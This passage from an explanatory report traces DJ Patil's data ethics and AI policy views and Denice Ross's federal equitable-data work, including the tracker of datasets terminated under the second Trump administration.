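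Madaio and colleagues also criticized yes-or-no questions, which Patil and his co-authors had chosen for their simplicity. The COMPAS dispute shows the problem with one item on the checklist, whether the team has tested for different error rates between groups. Northpointe could run that test, find the same gap as ProPublica, and truthfully answer yes. Madaio and colleagues therefore wrote items that tell teams to define their own fairness criteria and examine possible harms to each group.

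Their study recorded practitioners' beliefs and did not test whether a checklist made any product fairer. They recruited partly through AI mailing lists and personal contacts, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most developers. In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organizations to adapt the checklist to their own systems. Adapting it helped teams develop a shared language for fairness, but it took work that their employers did not value much.

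Patil and his co-authors had partly anticipated these findings. In O'Reilly's *Data's day of reckoning*, they wrote that individual responsibility is not enough and proposed changes to how companies work. They proposed that any member of a data team should be able to halt a release, as Toyota's workers could stop the production line by pulling a cord. Staff should have a protected way to take concerns past their managers, like the State Department's dissent channel for diplomats. Interviewers should ask job candidates what they would do if they discovered a proxy for race, a problem also raised in the 2016 report. These measures would deal with the social penalty that Madaio's participants described. But they depend on executives being willing to give up some control, and Wheeler's objection about enforcement applies to them as much as to a code.

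### Regulation and the federal rules on AI

In 2018 Patil welcomed the new privacy laws in the European Union and California, but he, Loukides and Mason argued that laws nearly always lag behind technology and that the people who write them often lack technical knowledge. The three also rejected review boards like those that approve medical experiments, arguing that they adapt too slowly. They noted that the Obama administration had spent nearly eight years pushing to update the consent rules for research.

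He was more definite in 2019, when he told Kampfe that the country needed a consumer data protection body modelled on the one for consumer finance. A standing agency would partly solve the problem of slow lawmaking, since it could revise its rules without a new act of Congress. Patil also wanted technologists and the people affected to help write the rules, a view close to Eubanks's criticism of the meeting he had opened a year earlier.

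Patil's next known involvement was with rules for the government's own use of AI. In November 2023 OMB published draft guidance for agencies. Stanford HAI's *DJ Patil*, his profile at the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists two responses to the draft by scholars from the institute and from Stanford's RegLab. Because these were group submissions, they are weak evidence of his own opinions.

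OMB issued the final guidance in March 2024. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI uses. They had to test any system that affected people's rights or safety and assess its impact by December or, in most cases, stop using it. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. The guidance made some of Patil's 2016 recommendations mandatory. In April 2025, under Trump, OMB replaced the guidance. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and inventories, and still had to test "high-impact" systems before using them, but OMB dropped the separate requirement on algorithmic discrimination.

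Patil has also advised the military. The podcast episode *DJ Patil*, from Summation with Auren Hoffman, introduces him as co-chair of "the taskforce on GenAi for the Pentagon". This is not an official name, and it could refer to Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created in 2023 to study generative AI, or to a separate advisory group. Patil was also an early investor in Rebellion Defense, a military software company, according to The AI Conference's *DJ Patil*. He may have had a financial interest in how quickly the Pentagon adopted AI.

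### The pace of AI

Patil has consistently favoured using AI quickly on serious problems. He told Kampfe in 2019 that people shouldn't stop using a technology because they don't fully understand it, citing antibiotics, which doctors adopted before they knew all the implications. Antibiotics saved many lives, but their overuse also produced resistant bacteria, the kind of consequence his fifth C is meant to identify.

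In an April 2025 interview for a Microsoft podcast, which Windpress (2025) reproduces, Patil said parents of children with rare diseases had taught him there was no time to waste. He advised leaders to ask what it would take to halve a project's timeline and double its impact. He thought the main obstacle was culture. AI companies were releasing new versions about ten times a year, while organizations were changing no faster than before. He wanted leaders to focus on helping people learn to use the tools.

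Patil is a general partner at the venture capital firm GreatPoint Ventures and sits on the board of Devoted Health, a health insurer he helped found. Faster adoption of AI could benefit both companies. His argument may still be right, and he made a similar one about medical data when he was in government.

In these interviews and essays, Patil describes near-term harms, such as biased decisions, leaked data and lost jobs. He does not call for slower AI development or discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

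Patil spoke again about the people affected by data in a talk at Georgetown University in November 2025. *Civic Technology and the Institutionalization of Human-Centered Data* (Yarowsky, 2025) recounts Patil's story of visiting a jail for a justice data project and asking inmates what they wished the president knew. Their answers showed him how little his datasets captured of their lives, and he concluded that designers should start with the people affected. The warning about generative AI came from the other speaker, Lisa Singh, who said that it is easy to build a model and never test it.

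### The 2026 listening tour

In 2026 Patil spent several months visiting universities, hospitals and companies to hear how AI and other changes were affecting them. He described the tour to the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Students at leading universities told him they had applied for more than 300 internships and received fewer than ten callbacks. Patil called this a "broken promise" because young people had gone to college on the understanding that it would lead to internships and jobs that let them repay their loans.

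He did not blame AI alone. Some students had lost places in doctoral programmes and medical schools because of budget cuts, and he thought the promise was broken whatever the cause. His evidence is anecdotal and can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak job market. Students who can't find work may also be more likely to attend such a meeting.

Patil proposed two remedies. One was for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to temporarily pay the AI costs of people who build something for their local community. He argued that this would cost the companies relatively little and put nobody out of work, because it would fill unmet needs. The other was his own programme for students without a summer internship, with mentors and two four-week sessions in which each student would make something to show employers. Both could help the students who take part, but neither would create many permanent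 jobs. O'Reilly went further than Patil and accused the AI companies of promoting a destructive story about mass unemployment.

Patil also worried about hospitals. Federal changes to health insurance had left fewer people able to afford care, and outpatient procedures such as colonoscopies had fallen by 20% to 30% at some hospitals. Some hospitals were losing $1 million a day. AI companies were urging hospitals to adopt new tools, while nurses at the Kaiser hospitals in California had demanded in contract talks that AI not be used at all. Patil thought that hospitals can't ignore AI, and that it should take over paperwork so that staff can do the jobs they trained for.

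He offered Devoted Health as a model. The company had spent years organizing its data into what he called a "tidy house", so it could use language models as soon as they arrived. Its pharmacists could build their own AI agents to watch for dangerous drug combinations, including those involving drugs prescribed by outside doctors. Another agent could then survey the pharmacists and combine their warnings into a check for every member. Patil did not say how many dangerous combinations the agents missed or how many false alarms they raised, which a team following his 2018 checklist would want to know. He did acknowledge the risk that staff who question company data through AI may not notice a flaw in how they phrased the question. He wanted guardrails against such errors but opposed giving access only to the experts who run the databases.

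## Ross and equitable data, 2021 to 2026

Before Ross became US Chief Data Scientist in November 2021, Biden had settled what the holder of the post would work on. On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, he signed *Executive Order 13985* (2021), which required agencies to assess whether their programmes created barriers for people of colour and other underserved groups. Those groups included religious minorities, disabled people, rural residents and anyone held back by persistent poverty. Agency heads had 200 days to review selected programmes and a year to plan how to deal with the barriers.

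Many agencies couldn't do this properly because their datasets did not distinguish the groups. Biden used the same order to create an Equitable Data Working Group to study the gaps and recommend ways to fill them. He put the CTO and the government's chief statistician in charge and made the Chief Data Scientist a member. Since nobody held that post in January 2021, OSTP chose Alondra Nelson to represent both the CTO and the Chief Data Scientist.

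### The working group's report

In April 2022 the group published *A Vision for Equitable Data*, which defined equitable data as data that allow rigorous assessment of whether government programmes treat everyone fairly. It set out three priority uses: producing survey estimates for underserved groups, giving outside researchers and communities more access to disaggregated data, and checking federal programmes for unequal treatment.

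The group also explained that the data were missing because agencies had generally not asked applicants about race or disability unless eligibility depended on the answer. An agency could add the question to its forms or match its records with those of another agency that had already asked. The group tried record matching with the Treasury's pandemic relief payments, arranging for the Treasury to share payment records with the Census Bureau, which could then analyse who had received the money.

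The report made five recommendations:

1. Make disaggregated data the norm while protecting privacy. This included revising the government's standard categories for race and ethnicity, which dated from 1997 and had no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.
2. Make more use of data the government already holds, through matching of the kind the Treasury and the Census Bureau tried.
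3. Hire and train people who can assess whether a programme is fair.
4. Work with states, local governments, tribes and a wider range of researchers.
5. Publish figures and simple tools that let the public check the government's progress.

### What disaggregation shows

Suppose a federal programme approves 800 of its 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Applied | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
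| Urban | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Rural | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The overall approval rate of 80% masks a gap of 25 percentage points between urban and rural applicants. Because four in five applicants are urban, the overall rate stays close to the urban rate and would look respectable even if the programme turned away half of its rural applicants. If the programme approved rural applicants at the same rate as urban ones, it would approve 50 more of them.

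The gap doesn't show that anyone discriminated. Perhaps more rural applicants are ineligible, or the form asks for a document that farmers rarely have. To find out, the agency has to divide the applicants further, for example by income or reason for refusal, which leaves fewer people in each group.

Surveys also have trouble measuring small groups. A national survey of 10,000 people will include about 50 from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population. An estimate of 50% for that group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The working group suggested larger samples and, for the smallest groups, combining several years of answers. Combining five years of the same survey would reduce the margin to about 6 points, but would also mix old answers with new ones.

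### The privacy cost

Disaggregation also makes people easier to identify. Suppose one rural county in the example had 12 applicants, and the programme rejected all three who were disabled. Anyone who knows that a disabled neighbour applied can tell from the table that she was rejected.

If the agency suppresses that figure but still publishes the county's total (7 of 12 approved) and the figure for applicants without disabilities (7 of 9), a reader can recover the suppressed figure by subtraction. The agency therefore has to suppress a second number too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had this problem with its figures for metropolitan areas, which forced it to suppress more of its county figures. It gave this as one reason to stop publishing income and GDP for metropolitan areas, as Ross and her colleague Chris Dick recount in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track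 Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026).

Agencies can instead add small random errors to the data. An error of up to three approvals hardly matters for the 200 rural applicants, whose rate would still be between 58.5% and 61.5%. For the three disabled applicants, it could turn a rate of zero into 100%. Both methods therefore do the most damage to the figures for the smallest groups, which the policy was meant to make visible. Agencies can also let approved researchers use the detailed records under supervision. This keeps the records accurate, but a rural advocacy group without a qualified researcher can't use them.

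### Ross's team and the subcommittee

In a September 2022 interview with FedScoop, *U.S. chief data scientist explains government's push for greater use*, Ross traced her approach to the Police Data Initiative. The initiative had persuaded police departments to publish their data, but she said it created no way to turn the data into action, "so that's why I'm back." Patil had responded to the same problem with better data products, while Ross wanted to build disaggregated data into the design of programmes.

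Ross's small OSTP team concentrated on Biden's largest priorities, including the 2021 infrastructure law, worth about $1.2 trillion. She helped the government's personnel office recruit data specialists for the agencies that would spend the money. She called agencies a "mixed bag" in how well they collected and used disaggregated data, and complained that their online collaboration tools mostly didn't work with one another.

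A permanent Subcommittee on Equitable Data replaced the working group. Ross co-chaired it with officials from OMB and the education and labor departments, and more than 20 agencies belonged to it. It operated under the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across departments. Like OSTP, the subcommittee could not compel agencies to act.

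The subcommittee had five subgroups. One, on infrastructure and climate spending, planned to carry out at least seven rapid assessments of funding programmes in 2023 and share the templates and code so that other programmes could repeat the analysis cheaply. Another worked on criminal justice statistics, a third on data about sexual orientation and gender identity, and a fourth on public access to data. The fifth was a network where more than 300 federal employees exchanged methods.

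In March 2023 the subcommittee described agencies' work in the National Science and Technology Council's *Progress on Implementation of the Recommendations of the Equitable Data Working Group* (2023). Among its cases:

- The Small Business Administration published federal contracting data by race and ethnicity for the first time. The administration wanted small disadvantaged businesses to receive 15% of contract dollars by 2025.
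- The Bureau of Justice Statistics enlarged and rearranged the sample of its crime victimization survey to produce estimates for the 22 most populous states.
- The Transportation Department built a map of disadvantaged census tracts, areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, to compare with the sites of proposed projects. County figures could have hidden a poor neighbourhood in a rich county.
- The Interior Department compared people who booked outdoor recreation through a federal website with the general population, to see which groups were making less use of public land.
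- The Energy Department tracked the demographics of business owners who applied for its research grants and showed the figures to the offices that sponsored the awards. It aimed to give 15% of first-stage awards to businesses owned by women or minorities by fiscal year 2025.

Ross deserves only part of the credit for this progress, because the report covers the period since January 2021, ten months before she arrived, and the agencies did the work themselves. She brought them together and spread methods that worked.

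### Publications and outcomes

In these cases, agencies published more data, built tools and set targets, but the cases don't show that rural applicants, disabled people or minority-owned firms received more as a result. The contracting and research targets ran to 2025, by which time Biden had left office.

Many agencies could not have measured an improvement anyway. In *Data for Equity*, Hunter (2023) reviewed 45 of the equity plans that more than 90 agencies had published in April 2022, and found that many agencies lacked the data to establish how fair their programmes were. The Education Department suspected that students of colour were less likely to complete the federal student aid form, but couldn't check because it had never asked applicants about race. Some agencies believed the law prevented them from collecting such data, or were unsure whether it did. Others admitted to gaps in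 their data but had no plan to fill them.

Hunter wrote the review for the research arm of a civil rights coalition that had advised the working group and wanted more data collection, so it was not neutral. But Hunter drew on the agencies' own plans, and criticized the administration for doing too little.

The review also found that only two of the 45 plans, from the Defense Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, discussed the risk that algorithms would make inequality worse. The 2016 report and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had tried to make this connection between AI and inequality.

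Duval-Diop inherited the subcommittee's 2023 programme when she succeeded Ross that May. The link between equitable data and AI became more pressing during her tenure. Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and agencies needed disaggregated data to comply with the OMB guidance on algorithmic discrimination that followed in 2024. Duval-Diop's role in the AI policy is unclear.

### The revocation of the equity order

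On 20 January 2025, exactly four years after Biden signed the equity order, Trump revoked it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, including the one on AI and a 2023 order that extended the equity work. It also cancelled the orders on infrastructure, policing and LGBTQ equality that three of the subcommittee's five subgroups were set up to support.

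Trump's stated reason was that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes had replaced "hard work, merit, and equality" with a "preferential hierarchy". He told agencies to end the programmes immediately. The order does not mention datasets. Agencies removed data mainly to comply with two other orders, one on DEI programmes and one on what the administration calls gender ideology, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Shortlist of Federal Data the Trump Administration Has Tampered With*.

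Agencies had used a map called the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool to direct climate and energy spending to disadvantaged places. The National Security Archive (2025) lists it among the removals in the days after the inauguration. The map was a poor example of racial preference because it left out race, an omission Hunter had criticized in 2023.

More often, agencies kept a dataset and deleted fields from it. In March 2025, the government removed race and ethnicity from the public database on its own workforce. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity. The Census Bureau added questions on sexual orientation and gender identity to its Household Pulse Survey in 2021. It no longer asks about gender identity in the survey, although the old answers are back online.

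The changes continued into the autumn of 2026. Zapler (2026), in *Trump escalates war on federal data*, reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to stop collecting the workforce figures by race, ethnicity, sex and job title that it had used for 60 years to investigate discrimination. Andrea Lucas, a commissioner appointed by Trump, argued that the reports burdened employers and encouraged discrimination against white workers.

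White House spokesman Kush Desai told Talking Points Memo that the administration remained committed to timely and accurate data, but not to data programmes "used to push DEI and other ideological agendas". He told Zapler that the administration refused to waste taxpayers' money on such programmes.

The Energy Department's grants show why the administration might object. The department gave offices figures on applicants' race and sex to inform their decisions, and it had a target for the result. Someone who believes officials should ignore race when awarding money could reasonably see this as a step towards racial preference. But an agency without such figures can't detect discrimination against anyone. Lucas's claim about white workers, for example, is hard to test without workforce figures by race. The equity order had also covered poor and rural people of every race.

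### Counting the losses

Ross had joined the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, and begun to track the changes. In Marketplace's *Federal data has been disappearing under Trump* (2025), she described a "targeted, surgical removal" of data that did not fit the administration's priorities. Newsday reported that she and other data specialists published a list of "dearly departed" datasets that Halloween. In August 2026 they replaced it with a more careful count, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*.

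News reports often say that 3,000 datasets were lost. Ross and Dick trace that number to the counter on data.gov, the government's data catalogue, which fell by about 3,000 in the first weeks of Trump's second term. They consider it a poor measure. Researchers at Harvard saw the catalogue grow by 6,000 entries in one month and shrink by 2,000 in the next, as agencies reorganized their websites. Much of what agencies took down to comply with the first orders also came back.

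The tracker counts products instead of files, so 350 discontinued series of producer prices count as one. An entry qualifies in one of three ways:

- an agency stops collecting the data;
- an agency drops an index or model that outsiders could not easily reproduce, or that needs official status to be useful;
- an agency removes important fields from a dataset that continues.

Each entry needs primary evidence, such as an agency notice or a regulatory filing. The total leaves out data that agencies removed only temporarily.

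The team had found 28 terminated datasets with this method by July 2026. The 5 October update lists 38, along with more than 300 other entries for removals such as deleted fields and tools. The increase may include datasets that agencies ended before the summer, because the team also adds older cases when it finds evidence of them.

The Agriculture Department ended a survey of farm wages that the government had used to set minimum pay for foreign workers on seasonal farm visas. The government also shut down a database of misconduct by federal law enforcement officers. Outsiders can't rebuild the database because the records are inside the agencies.

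### Objections to the tracker

Every administration ends some datasets, and the tracker has no comparable count for earlier presidents. Without one, nobody can tell whether 38 in 21 months is unusual. In their Federation of American Scientists post, Ross and Dick acknowledge this "baseline problem" and try to exclude routine closures by judgment, which is open to dispute. For example, they left out BEA's figures for metropolitan areas because the agency had given good technical reasons and still published the county data, but elsewhere in the post they cite those figures as an example of the discontinued BEA tables that they count as a single product.

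They kept the Agriculture Department's annual survey of mink farms because mink had passed COVID to people, even though the industry is shrinking and the department considered the survey unnecessary. The COVID transmission is a reason to continue the survey, but it isn't evidence that politics ended it.

Other entries in the tracker fit poorly with the idea of a surgical removal. In February 2026 the Energy Information Administration discontinued a report on petroleum storage, but the last edition had appeared in May 2024, under Biden. The research group Climate Central has taken over the government's tally of billion-dollar weather disasters, and the same scientist still leads it. The tracker includes both facts, so a sceptical reader can discount these entries.

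Ross's description fits the deleted fields much better. Agencies have removed gender identity, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity from hundreds of datasets, which is hard to explain as routine maintenance. Ross has a stake in the dispute, since she helped run the programme that Trump revoked. But the administration says it won't support data programmes that promote DEI, so it largely agrees with her about which data it is targeting, though not about whether the public needs them.

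The tracker may also miss losses. The Data Rescue Project, whose volunteers save copies of federal data, says an exact count is impossible. Agencies must usually invite public comment before they change a survey, but not before they end one, unless a regulation depends on the survey. They typically have no legal duty to give any notice for data from satellites and other sensors.

### The Data Policy Institute

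On 30 June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists launched a Data Policy Institute led by Ross. The institute monitors datasets, helps their users respond to official notices, and develops proposals for better data policy. Its webinars on individual notices have drawn hundreds of people, according to FedScoop. It doesn't want to restore the old system exactly, because survey response rates were already falling. It also argues that questions such as how AI affects jobs require agencies to combine their data far more than the old system allowed.

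In May 2026 Ross and Christopher Marcum, a former OMB statistician, published the Federal Data Field Guide to explain what federal data are for. It imitates a wildlife guide and gives each kind of data an animal or insect as a mascot. It has eight categories: statistical, administrative, geospatial, scientific, accountability, evaluation, navigation and reference data. Reference data, one of the less familiar categories, include the Social Security Administration's list of conditions that qualify for faster disability benefits, which helps a 45-year-old with early-onset Alzheimer's disease get a decision sooner. Ross has used the guide to teach congressional staff.

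Ross told FedScoop that the government's lost capacity might be the hardest damage to repair. Volunteers can copy a file before an agency deletes it, and a later administration can put a question back on a form. But that administration can't collect answers for the missed years, and it needs staff who know how the survey worked. Without a central operation, the federal survey of new mothers still collects answers, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer publishes them nationally or applies the standard weights that make states' results comparable. A survey on violence against children finished its pilot and then lost its whole team to layoffs, and the government never published the results.
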